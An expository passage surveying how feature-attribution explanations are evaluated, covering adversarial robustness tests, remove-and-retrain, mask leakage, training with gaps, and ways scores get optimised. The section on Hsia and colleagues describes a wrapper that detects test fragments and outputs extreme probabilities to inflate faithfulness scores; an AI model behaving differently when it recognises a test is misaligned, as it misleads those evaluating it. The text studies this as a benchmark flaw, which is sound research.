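Hsieh and colleagues avoid removing inputs altogether. They look for an adversarial change, one chosen specifically to make the classifier give a different answer. Robustness-S is the size of the smallest such change when a set S determines which inputs may change and which stay fixed:

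min ‖δ‖, where x + δ gets a different class from x, and δ_i = 0 for every fixed input i.

Here δ is the list of changes to the inputs, and ‖δ‖ is its size. The measure has two forms:

- In the retaining form, the top-k set stays fixed and only the other inputs may change. A larger result is better, because it means that the prediction is hard to alter while the top-ranked inputs stay in place.
- In the excluding form, only the top-k set may change. A smaller result is better, because it means that a slight change to those inputs is enough.

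Suppose a linear classifier has weights 3 and 4, and its score is 12 above the point where the class changes. To reach that point by changing one input, the first must fall by 12/3 = 4 or the second by 12/4 = 3. If both may change, the smallest change has Euclidean length 12/√(3² + 4²) = 12/5 = 2.4, and it lowers the first input by 1.44 and the second by 1.92.

At k = 1, a ranking with the second input on top scores 3 in the excluding form and 4 in the retaining form. The opposite ranking scores 4 and 3, so it is worse in both forms. Neither result depends on a replacement value.

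Using small adversarial changes instead of a fixed neutral value removes the bias behind the black-dog problem. In a picture of a handwritten 7, some black pixels matter because the digit would look like a 9 if they were white. An adversarial change can turn those pixels white, so the excluding form of the test credits an attribution that ranks them highly.

However, avoiding a replacement value means making other choices, such as the scale of the inputs. If the first input is a length in metres, measuring it in kilometres changes its weight from 3 to 3,000 and the required change from 4 to 0.004. The first input now ranks above the second, although the classifier makes the same decisions. Columns in a table, unlike pixels, don't share a common scale, and standardising them to create one is also a choice.

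The result also depends on how distance is measured. The calculation above uses straight-line distance, as Hsieh and colleagues do. Suppose one top-2 set has weights 5 and 1, another has weights 4 and 4, and the margin is still 12. By straight-line distance, the smallest changes are 2.35 and 2.12, so the set with equal weights scores better on the excluding form. If distance is instead the sum of the individual changes, they are 2.4 and 3, and the set with weights 5 and 1 scores better.

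For a large neural network, nobody can compute the exact size of the smallest change that alters the class in a reasonable time. Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the allowed inputs in the direction most likely to change the class. The smallest change is no larger than the one a successful attack finds, but a weak attack can miss a much smaller one. Overestimating the smallest change makes a ranking look better in the retaining form and worse in the excluding form. It can also reverse a comparison if the attack works better on one set of pixels than on another. The test needs far more computation than a deletion curve with one fixed value, because each attack took up to 100 steps, with a further search over sizes, and Hsieh and colleagues repeated it for nine values of k.

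They evaluated several attribution methods on 100 examples from each dataset. The scores below are areas under the curves for ImageNet photographs.

| Attribution method | Retaining form (higher is better) | Excluding form (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 27.1 | 45.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 26.0 | 46.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.3 | 58.5 |
| Random | 18.0 | 56.1 |

Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient method does well because it has no reference input. The linear example offers another reason. When one input changes at a time, the required change is the margin divided by the size of that input's weight, so the best ranking orders inputs by the size of their weights, as the gradient method does. Robustness-S may therefore favour gradients for the same reason that a test with black favours methods that start from black.

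The effect of a small change is also weak evidence of what would happen if an input were missing. Hsieh and colleagues argue that a prediction which survives the worst possible change should also survive ordinary replacements. This holds only for replacements smaller than the change they measured. In the linear example, with the second input fixed, the class stays the same as long as the first moves by less than 4, but a replacement value could be 10 away. Their experiments support a looser connection. A method they designed to do well on Robustness-S had the best insertion score on handwritten digits when random values filled the gaps (271, against 229 for expected gradients), but integrated gradients scored higher than it did when black filled them (803 against 502).

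## Adapting the model to missing inputs: retraining and fine-tuning

Averaging, generated replacements and adversarial changes all leave the model unchanged. An experimenter can instead train the model on examples with missing inputs, so that it learns to handle them. If accuracy still falls when the top-ranked inputs are missing, the fall can't be due only to the model's unfamiliarity with such examples.

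In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on complete photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the network's inability to handle the filled-in pixels, not from a lack of information.

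### Remove-and-retrain and keep-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.
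5. Repeat with several shares of pixels, several networks for each share, and a random ranking.

Keep-and-retrain differs only in the second step, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. The two tests together required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

The table gives the average accuracy on ImageNet. Squared SmoothGrad squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance, so neither produces negative scores.

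| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 53.4 |

The second column gives a reason to doubt Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that the gradient method, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are no better than random at finding the informative pixels. With integrated gradients, new networks reached 70.4% from the top tenth of the pixels and 68.2% from the bottom tenth, both well above the 63.5% for a random tenth. A ranking without information would score the same as random at both ends, whereas this one picks out informative pixels but puts some of them last.

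VarGrad has the opposite pattern. It easily wins the removal test, but its top-ranked tenth of inputs is less useful to a new network than a random tenth. Hooker and colleagues gave little weight to the keep-and-retrain test because most of the scores on that test were close together.

### The shape of the gaps

One reason both ends of a ranking can be informative is that the gaps left by removed inputs reveal the class. Suppose a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a correct attribution ranks the object's pixels first. Removing them leaves a blank area where the object was. A new network trained on these pictures can infer the side from the blank's position, so its accuracy stays high and the correct attribution fails the test.

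Rong, Leemann and colleagues give this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, where they also measure the leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the masks alone, which record the positions of the pixels an attribution selected but not their colours. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

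They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the altered image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits the accuracy that a new network can reach. The first term on the right is the information that the remaining pixel values give about the class once the mask is known, which the test should measure. The second is the information that the mask gives about the class, and the third is the part of that information not already present in the altered image. When one colour fills every gap, a network can detect exactly which pixels are missing, so the third term is zero and the class information leaked by the mask counts in full.

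Noisy linear imputation makes the gaps harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate is 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise exact averages.

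Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with each version of the test and calculated the rank correlations between the results.

| Versions compared | One fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
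| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Once they used the new filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking, so they propose skipping it. Without retraining, evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. This agreement is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence that the rankings are correct. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the filling can restore much of an isolated missing pixel. The tests with and without retraining may therefore agree partly because neither removes much information.

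Accuracy after retraining also depends on how the missing pixels are grouped. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased half of each photograph in a collection of birds and trained new networks. Accuracy was 71.0% when they erased scattered random pixels and 28.2% when they erased one random rectangle of the same area. When they erased 90% of each photograph, accuracy was 62.0% with scattered pixels and 5.3% with a rectangle. In Hooker and colleagues' images, removing the pixels ranked highest by VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad tended to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' large lead over scattered random pixels may come from grouping.

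Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before using them, which makes the selected pixels more clustered. Blurring lowered accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with remove-and-retrain and in 78 of 81 with noisy linear imputation. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, so a better score doesn't prove that the map contains more. The blurred ranking isn't necessarily less faithful, though, because blurring may remove noise and show more clearly which regions the model used. Testing a random ranking with the same amount of clustering would help to separate the effect of clustering from that of noise removal.

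### Negative scores

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why the lowest-ranked inputs can be informative. When the ranking is signed, remove-and-retrain leaves evidence against the predicted class in the image, and a new model can learn to treat that evidence as support for the class.

Suppose a network sorts equal numbers of photographs of cats, foxes and hens. Pointed ears are visible in half the cat photographs and 90% of the fox photographs, so only 36% of the photographs with visible ears show a cat. The attribution gives the ears a negative score for "cat" and a high positive score for "fox". Removing the top-ranked pixels therefore erases the ears from the foxes but leaves them on the cats, so every altered photograph with visible ears shows a cat.

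Cai and colleagues state as a theorem that such shared evidence always becomes more informative about the class. Their proof uses an approximation that holds only when removal affects a small share of the images, and the theorem fails without that condition. Suppose ears are visible in every fox photograph but in only 1% of the cat photographs. Before removal, seeing ears almost rules out a cat. After removal, visible ears identify a few cats but reveal little about the other images, and their information about "cat" falls from 0.23 to 0.005 bits. The problem is therefore real when the evidence is common in both classes, but it isn't universal.

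Even part of the correct object can get a negative attribution score. A classifier usually turns raw class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so an input can raise the correct class's raw score and still lower its probability if it raises another class's score more. If the raw scores are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "fox", the probability of "cat" is 0.88. A patch of fur that adds 1 to "cat" and 2 to "fox" lowers it to 0.73.

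Ranking by the absolute value of the score would remove the shared evidence too. But Cai and colleagues prefer keep-and-retrain because removal also fails when a model ignores useful inputs. Remove-and-retrain in effect tests whether an attribution found everything relevant to the task, which it can't be expected to do if the model didn't use everything. Keep-and-retrain tests only whether the top-ranked inputs are useful.

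They also answer Hooker and colleagues' complaint that keep-and-retrain barely separates the methods. They think remove-and-retrain seemed to separate them better because the comparison mixed signed rankings with rankings by size. The ImageNet results support this, since accuracy among the three signed methods in the table varies by 3.6 points with remove-and-retrain and 3.4 points with keep-and-retrain.

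The sign of the scores can't be the whole explanation, however. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a basic method's scores made it only slightly better than random and still far worse than VarGrad.

### Fine-tuning only the last layer

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of computation and replaces the model being tested. Cai and colleagues propose two versions of keep-and-retrain that need less computation. One continues training the original network on altered copies of 20% of the training images. The other, KAFT-C, uses 10% of the images and changes only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. They estimate that KAFT-C is about 100 times faster than full retraining if it also uses a tenth of the training passes.

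They tested the schemes on handwritten digits (MNIST, with a small convolutional network), small photographs (CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet) and larger photographs (STL10, with an EfficientNet-B0). The table shows average accuracy over five runs with 90% of the pixels replaced.

| Data and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, remove-and-retrain (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
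| MNIST, keep-and-retrain | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, keep and tune head | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, remove-and-retrain (lower is better) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, keep-and-retrain | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10, keep and tune head | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| STL10, remove-and-retrain (lower is better) | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10, keep-and-retrain | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
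| STL10, keep and tune head | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

Every attribution did worse than random when the test removed the top-ranked pixels and better than random when it kept them. Cai and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the attributions work. But on CIFAR-10, new networks reached 83.5% accuracy with SmoothGrad's top-ranked tenth of pixels and 84.2% with its bottom-ranked tenth, so reversing the ranking would do at least as well on keep-and-retrain. SmoothGrad's 20-point lead over random therefore doesn't show that its top-ranked pixels matter more than its bottom-ranked ones. Leakage through the mask may also contribute to the lead, since it raises accuracy, which helps a ranking when the test keeps pixels.

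For an overall score, Cai and colleagues combine two head-only tests. One keeps the highest-ranked pixels, and the other removes the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves as the share of replaced pixels rises from 10% to 90%. They applied it to two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet50 and a Swin transformer (SwinT). Cai and colleagues report these areas, where higher is better:

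| Attribution method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

### Whether integrated gradients should win

Cai and colleagues judge the schemes partly by whether they produce the ranking that theory predicts, with integrated gradients first, SmoothGrad second and the gradient method last. They argue that integrated gradients should rank first because it compares the input with an explicit reference input. They use the same reference input as the replacement value in the test.

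Integrated gradients therefore has an advantage, because it uses the same reference input as the test. It rarely ranks a pixel in the top k when replacing that pixel would have no effect, while the gradient method and SmoothGrad may often do so.

The digit results seem to show this. When Cai and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels with the largest integrated-gradients scores, accuracy was 11.35% in every run, which is the accuracy of a network that predicts "1" for every test image. The altered images were therefore probably blank. If the reference input is black, ranking pixels by brightness, without using any model, would blank the images just as well.

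On ResNet50, the comparison with gradient times input gives a rough estimate of the advantage. Multiplying the gradient by the input raises its score from 2.84 to 13.04, more than half of the way to integrated gradients' 21.50. The rest of the lead may come from averaging along the path, which is the part the theory supports. Repeating the test with a different replacement value would show how much of the lead remains.

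On SwinT, integrated gradients almost fails, and SmoothGrad, which has no reference input, beats it by 11 points. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes, both in the attribution method:

- The model's output may be flat along most of the path from the reference input, so that averaging mostly collects derivatives that say little.
- Opposing effects may cancel. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input, integrated gradients gives both inputs zero, although changing either to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

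Adding noise to the path could help with cancellation, which fits the jump from 3.31 to 30.05. The large differences between methods also show that the test can separate rankings on this network, so the failure of integrated gradients should be taken seriously. But Cai and colleagues treat this poor result as a fault in integrated gradients, so a win for the method can't count as confirmation of the test. The small experiments don't fully match the prediction either. With full retraining on CIFAR-10, the lead over SmoothGrad was only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

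### Testing a different model

The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different model from the one the attribution explains. According to *GANMEX* (2020), remove-and-retrain indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than it measures a particular model.

Suppose two columns of a table are identical, and the model reads only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first column top, but it fails remove-and-retrain because a new model can use the second column and lose no accuracy. An attribution that wrongly ranks the second column top passes keep-and-retrain because a new model can learn just as well from that column.

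Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original. They reply that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the inputs were either uninformative or duplicated elsewhere. Removing progressively larger shares of the inputs should reveal duplicates, because accuracy should fall suddenly once the last copy is gone. But a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the original model used the removed inputs, since a network can ignore useful inputs, as the one in *AttributionLab* did with the objects at the centre. And testing several shares can show that duplicates exist, but not which copy the original model used.

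Hooker and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial data that has 16 inputs. Four of them contain a signal, and all 16 contain noise from the same source, about ten times as strong as the signal. They used a ranking that put the 12 inputs without signal first. Removing those 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of the original linear model, but retrained models lost no accuracy until they began removing the signal inputs as well. They conclude that only retraining correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

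But the original model does use the 12 inputs, because it subtracts them from the others to cancel the noise. In a simpler case, x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ then recovers the signal exactly, and setting x₂ to zero brings the noise back. The retrained models could cancel the noise by using only the four signal inputs. The ranking may still be poor, but retraining hid the original model's dependence on the 12 inputs.

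Tuning only the head is a compromise between leaving the model unchanged and retraining it fully. If the frozen layers ignore the second of two identical columns, a new head can't start using it. But a new head also can't fix how the frozen layers respond to unfamiliar inputs, so more of that problem remains than after full retraining. When only a random tenth of the pixels was kept in CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 63.3% after full retraining and 19.1% after tuning the head, compared with 10% for guessing.

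### Training with gaps from the start

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to the usual argument for retraining, which is that a fall in confidence could come from either unfamiliar inputs or lost information. They say this distinction is unnecessary for a single trained model, because replacing the inputs caused the fall, and a model for which the altered inputs were familiar would be a different model.

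They still see a reason to avoid unfamiliar inputs, which is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends largely on the model's prior (the tendencies that its design and training settings give it) and on its random starting weights. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. The explanation then depends on the model's output for an input containing only the mask token, and the training data contained nothing about that input. Another random start could give a different output and so a different explanation.

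Hase and colleagues prepare the model for missing words during training. For every text in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. When random words were missing, these models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than models trained normally, and most of the difference between replacement methods disappeared.

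Training on texts with gaps also changed the test scores. Hase and colleagues drew random sets of words for each text and kept the best set they found. On a dataset of yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness of these sets was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on texts with gaps. They attribute such differences to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find words whose removal sharply lowers the model's confidence. Another possible cause is that a model trained on fragments learns to use more of the text and so depends less on any few words. In that case, the lower score may correctly reflect a change in how the model works.

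*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea when fine-tuning models that already have a mask token. It checks the result by testing models on fully masked texts. A model given only mask tokens has no information about the text, so it should do as well as always giving the most common answer. Models fine-tuned with masks roughly matched that baseline, while models fine-tuned on complete texts did worse. Fine-tuning with masks caused no general loss of performance, though it took about twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two tasks. The check works only for fully masked texts, because nobody knows how accurate a model should be with, say, half the words missing.

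Both methods avoid the main objection to retraining, because people test the same model they use. Because the training gaps are random, training does not teach the model to treat them as evidence. But a top-k set is not random. If an attribution always selects the adjectives, the test produces texts without adjectives, which random masking rarely does in a long text. Hase and colleagues chose random gaps because computing attributions throughout training would take too much computation.

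This solution doesn't work for explaining an existing model if its developers trained it without missing inputs. Retraining it with missing inputs might produce a model that is easier to test, but explanations of the new model would not account for decisions the old one has already made.

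## What a high score means when a model or an explanation is optimised for it

Hase and colleagues trained models on texts with gaps to make the test results easier to interpret, and the scores changed a lot. A developer can also adjust the training just to get a high score. Both criteria depend on how a model responds to altered inputs, and that response can change while the model's predictions on unaltered inputs stay the same.

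### A wrapper that recognises the test

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving any explanation. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

They put a wrapper around a BERT classifier. For each attribution method, they trained a second BERT model, the case detector, to tell full texts from two kinds of fragment: the top-ranked 10% of the words alone, and the text without those words. For a fragment, the detector also guesses which label the classifier predicted from the full text. The wrapper then gives one of three outputs:

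- For a full text, it gives the classifier's ordinary output.
- For the top-ranked words alone, it gives the guessed label a probability of 1.
- For a text without those words, it gives the guessed label a probability of 0.

Suppose the classifier gives a film review a 0.8 probability of being positive, and 0.75 without the top-ranked words, so comprehensiveness is 0.05. If the detector is right, the wrapper lowers the 0.75 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.8. The ranking and the prediction for the full review don't change.

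The table shows comprehensiveness on three of the five datasets. MultiRC consists of reading-comprehension questions.

| Attribution method | Film reviews | With wrapper | Yes/no questions | With wrapper | MultiRC | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
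| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

On MultiRC, random words with the wrapper scored 0.75, more than twice LIME's score without it. Sufficiency improved less, by an average of 0.05 on film reviews and 0.20 on yes/no questions, partly because the classifier was already confident when it saw only the top-ranked words. The classifier's F1 score didn't change on three datasets and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other two.

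The random scores for film reviews and yes/no questions are identical, and so are several scores for the medical articles and the fact-checking data. This looks like a copying error in the paper, but the large increases also appear in the other rows.

The wrapper works because the fragments are easy to recognise. A tenth of a review doesn't read like a full review, and the detectors identified the right case 77.5% to 99.8% of the time. A conspicuous replacement value would make detection even easier, since a wrapper could look for mask tokens or black squares. Detection would be much harder if altered inputs looked like ordinary ones.

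Few developers would build such a wrapper, but ordinary training could have a similar effect. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* adds insertion and deletion scores to the model's training objective. Training can then improve these scores by making the model rely on fewer inputs, which is a real change in how it works, or by teaching it a special response to masked inputs. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which happened.

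A random control might expose a wrapper if random fragments didn't trigger it. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attribution method, including the random one, so their results don't show whether this would work. They do show that a model's higher score is poor evidence that its explanations are more faithful than another model's.

### Searching for the best-scoring order

An experimenter can also keep the model fixed and optimise the ranking. Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the inputs, so some order must score best. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, search for that order with a method called TRACE.

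An image divided into 49 patches has about 6 × 10⁶² possible patch orders. Wang and Wang prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They use simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two patches in the order and keeps every swap that improves the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some swaps that don't, mostly early on.

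To see how close simulated annealing comes to the best order of patches, they used images with only 16 patches. These have 65,536 possible sets of patches, few enough to find the best set of each size separately. No order can score better than those sets, and simulated annealing scored nearly as well.

Like Blücher and colleagues, Wang and Wang score an order of inputs by its insertion area minus its deletion area. On a ResNet-18 with zeros as the replacement value, TRACE scored 31.7, while Grad-CAM, the best of eight existing methods, scored 16.2. TRACE also scored highest on the five other networks. TRACE was bound to do well because it searches for a high score, but the size of the gap shows how far existing methods are from the maximum.

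Wang and Wang's search produced noisier maps when it used smaller patches. When they searched only for the removal order that lowers the output fastest, the patches ranked as unimportant also made the output fall quickly when removed first. They conclude that this search finds patches whose removal makes the picture strange, rather than patches that carry the evidence. Duplicated evidence could also produce this pattern, but another result supports their explanation. When they removed random patches covering the same total area, the output fell faster with small patches than with large ones.

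They therefore recommend removing large patches, either with the least relevant first or by combining that order with most relevant first. They also report that the replacement value hardly matters with large patches, because TRACE's best scores were similar for zeros, the average colour and blur. Similar scores don't show that the value hardly matters for rankings, since a new search for each value could reach them with different orders.

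### Training a network to produce high-scoring rankings

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce such rankings without a separate search for each new image. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had optimised the curves directly before, but Wang and Wang had done so two years earlier.

Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network that reads the classifier's internal representations and scores every pixel. Training repeats these steps:

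1. Score the pixels of a training image and draw six values of k at random.
2. For each k, add random noise to the scores, keep the k highest-scoring pixels, and replace the rest with zeros, blur or noise.
3. Run the classifier on the result and adjust the second network to raise the probability of the original class.

A hard cut between kept and replaced pixels has no useful derivative, so the third step uses a smooth approximation of the cut to calculate the adjustment.

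Møller and colleagues trained their method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows the area under the insertion curve, with blur as the neutral value, minus the area under the deletion curve, with zeros as the neutral value. NEMt is an earlier trained method from the same research group.

| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
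| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM had the highest average, but it came fifth on VGG16. Of its three leads in the table, only the one on ConvNeXt met the paper's significance threshold of 0.001. Its average run time was 0.004 seconds, compared with 12.8 for RISE, after 12 to 16 minutes of training for each classifier.

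On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM beat RISE and integrated gradients whether the test used zeros, noise or blur, though its lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM had been trained with all three replacements, so a version trained only with noise gives better evidence of robustness. That version scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses only zeros and blur, so the ranking doesn't depend on having seen the test's replacement values in training.

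Ra-NEM also needed to replace the smallest share of a photograph with zeros to change the predicted class (16.8% on ResNet50, compared with 24.2% for RISE), but this is another removal test and could share the same faults. Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights. But the second network reads the classifier's internal representations, so randomising the weights would probably change the maps whether or not they were faithful.

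### Selections that encode the answer

Some methods train a selector, which chooses the inputs to keep, together with a predictor that sees only those inputs. The predictor can then learn to infer the label from which inputs were kept, rather than from their values. Under remove-and-retrain, the pattern of removed inputs reveals the class by accident, but here the training objective encourages the selector to encode the label in its choice and the predictor to decode it.

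In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show that an explanation method can encode the label in its choice of inputs. They tested a method called L2X on handwritten digits. L2X kept a single pixel of each image, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. The selector, which chooses the pixel, receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit and keep a pixel whose position stands for that class. The predictor can then identify the digit from the pixel's position alone, whatever its brightness. Jethani and colleagues prove that one input is enough for such a code whenever the inputs fully determine the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes.

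A selector can also leave out an input that determines which others matter. In one medical example, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting death. The selector can use the blood test to choose which image to keep, then omit the test from the explanation.

Retraining on the selected inputs doesn't reveal whether the selection encodes the label, because the new predictor can learn that code too. Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on examples with each input removed at random with probability one half. These random gaps carry no information about the label, so the evaluator has no code to learn. It then predicts the label from the selected inputs.

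When EVAL-X made predictions from the single pixels L2X selected, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the level of guessing. REAL-X, the paper's own method, also trains its predictor on inputs with random gaps, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

EVAL-X also has a problem with unfamiliar inputs. It trains on about 392 of a digit image's 784 pixels at a time, and practically never on just one. This may partly explain its failure on L2X's selections, although Jethani and colleagues report that EVAL-X gave results similar to those of models trained separately on each set of inputs.

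Hsia and colleagues found a code that EVAL-X misses. They took the label a classifier had predicted for a film review and selected the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. They used nothing else from the classifier. The evaluator's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words and 92.4% with 100, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. They count a fall of more than 10% as detection, so EVAL-X detected neither selection.

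The evaluator correctly treats words like "awful" as evidence of a negative review. But if a review contains both "awful" and "brilliant", this procedure picks whichever word matches the prediction, even if the classifier ignored both. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a method that uses the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is by leaving out evidence against it.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal criterion for such leaks. A selector leaks the label if knowing that it made the selection changes the label probabilities.

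### Whether the same method can justify a wrong label

One way to detect one-sided selection is to run the method on a label to which the model gives almost no probability. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) did this in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, using small photographs from CIFAR-10. For one photograph, a network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. A search for pixels that support "frog" still found a mask with an insertion area of 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the "bird" mask. Carter and colleagues' pixel experiments lacked this wrong-class control. The result shows that a high insertion score can be weak evidence about the full photograph.

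Gupta and colleagues therefore require a mask for every label and compare two numbers for each label a. The first, f_a, is its probability for the full image, and g_a is the insertion area for the mask that supports it. Their two scores are

completeness = min(1, max(g_a, 0.01) / f_a), and

soundness = min(1, max(f_a, 0.001) / g_a).

Completeness is low when the mask supports a label less than the full image does, and soundness is low when the mask supports it more. Li and colleagues use the same two words for different measures. The small constants limit the effect of labels with tiny probabilities. Gupta and colleagues take each image's lowest score over all labels, then average these scores.

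For one photograph, a network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. One version of the method produced areas of 0.70 and 0.29, so completeness was 1 for both labels, but soundness for "desktop computer" was only 0.44. Another version made masks smoother by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels more strongly. It produced areas of 0.65 and 0.15, and the lowest completeness was 0.97 and the lowest soundness 0.89.

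The table shows results for 1,000 photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Insertion area | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, standard | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same with weaker smoothing | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Earlier mask method by Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Random map | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
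| Blob at the centre of every image | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Weaker smoothing improves the insertion area but makes it easier to justify wrong labels, so choosing a method by insertion area alone would favour the less sound version. The blob, which uses neither the model nor the image's content, matches the standard method's insertion area, probably because photographers tend to put objects in the middle.

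Soundness also has weaknesses. Phang and colleagues' method gets a high soundness score by returning the same mask for every label, rather than choosing masks to support the unlikely ones. Gupta and colleagues check for this by measuring completeness on labels other than the predicted one.

A correct mask can also get a low soundness score. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the network assigns 0.9 to "dog" and 0.05 to "cat". A mask that keeps the cat and hides the dog might have an area of 0.5 for "cat", so its soundness would be only 0.1. Yet the mask correctly shows evidence for "cat" that the dog had outweighed. A wrong label is therefore a fair control only when the full image contains little real evidence for that label.

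### A faulty score or the best explanation

Optimising for a score can be seen as exposing a fault in the score or as finding the explanation that the score defines as best. Hsia and colleagues take the first view. They accept optimising a benchmark within its rules, since they think a good benchmark should turn that effort into real progress, but they argue that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and EVAL-X don't do this.

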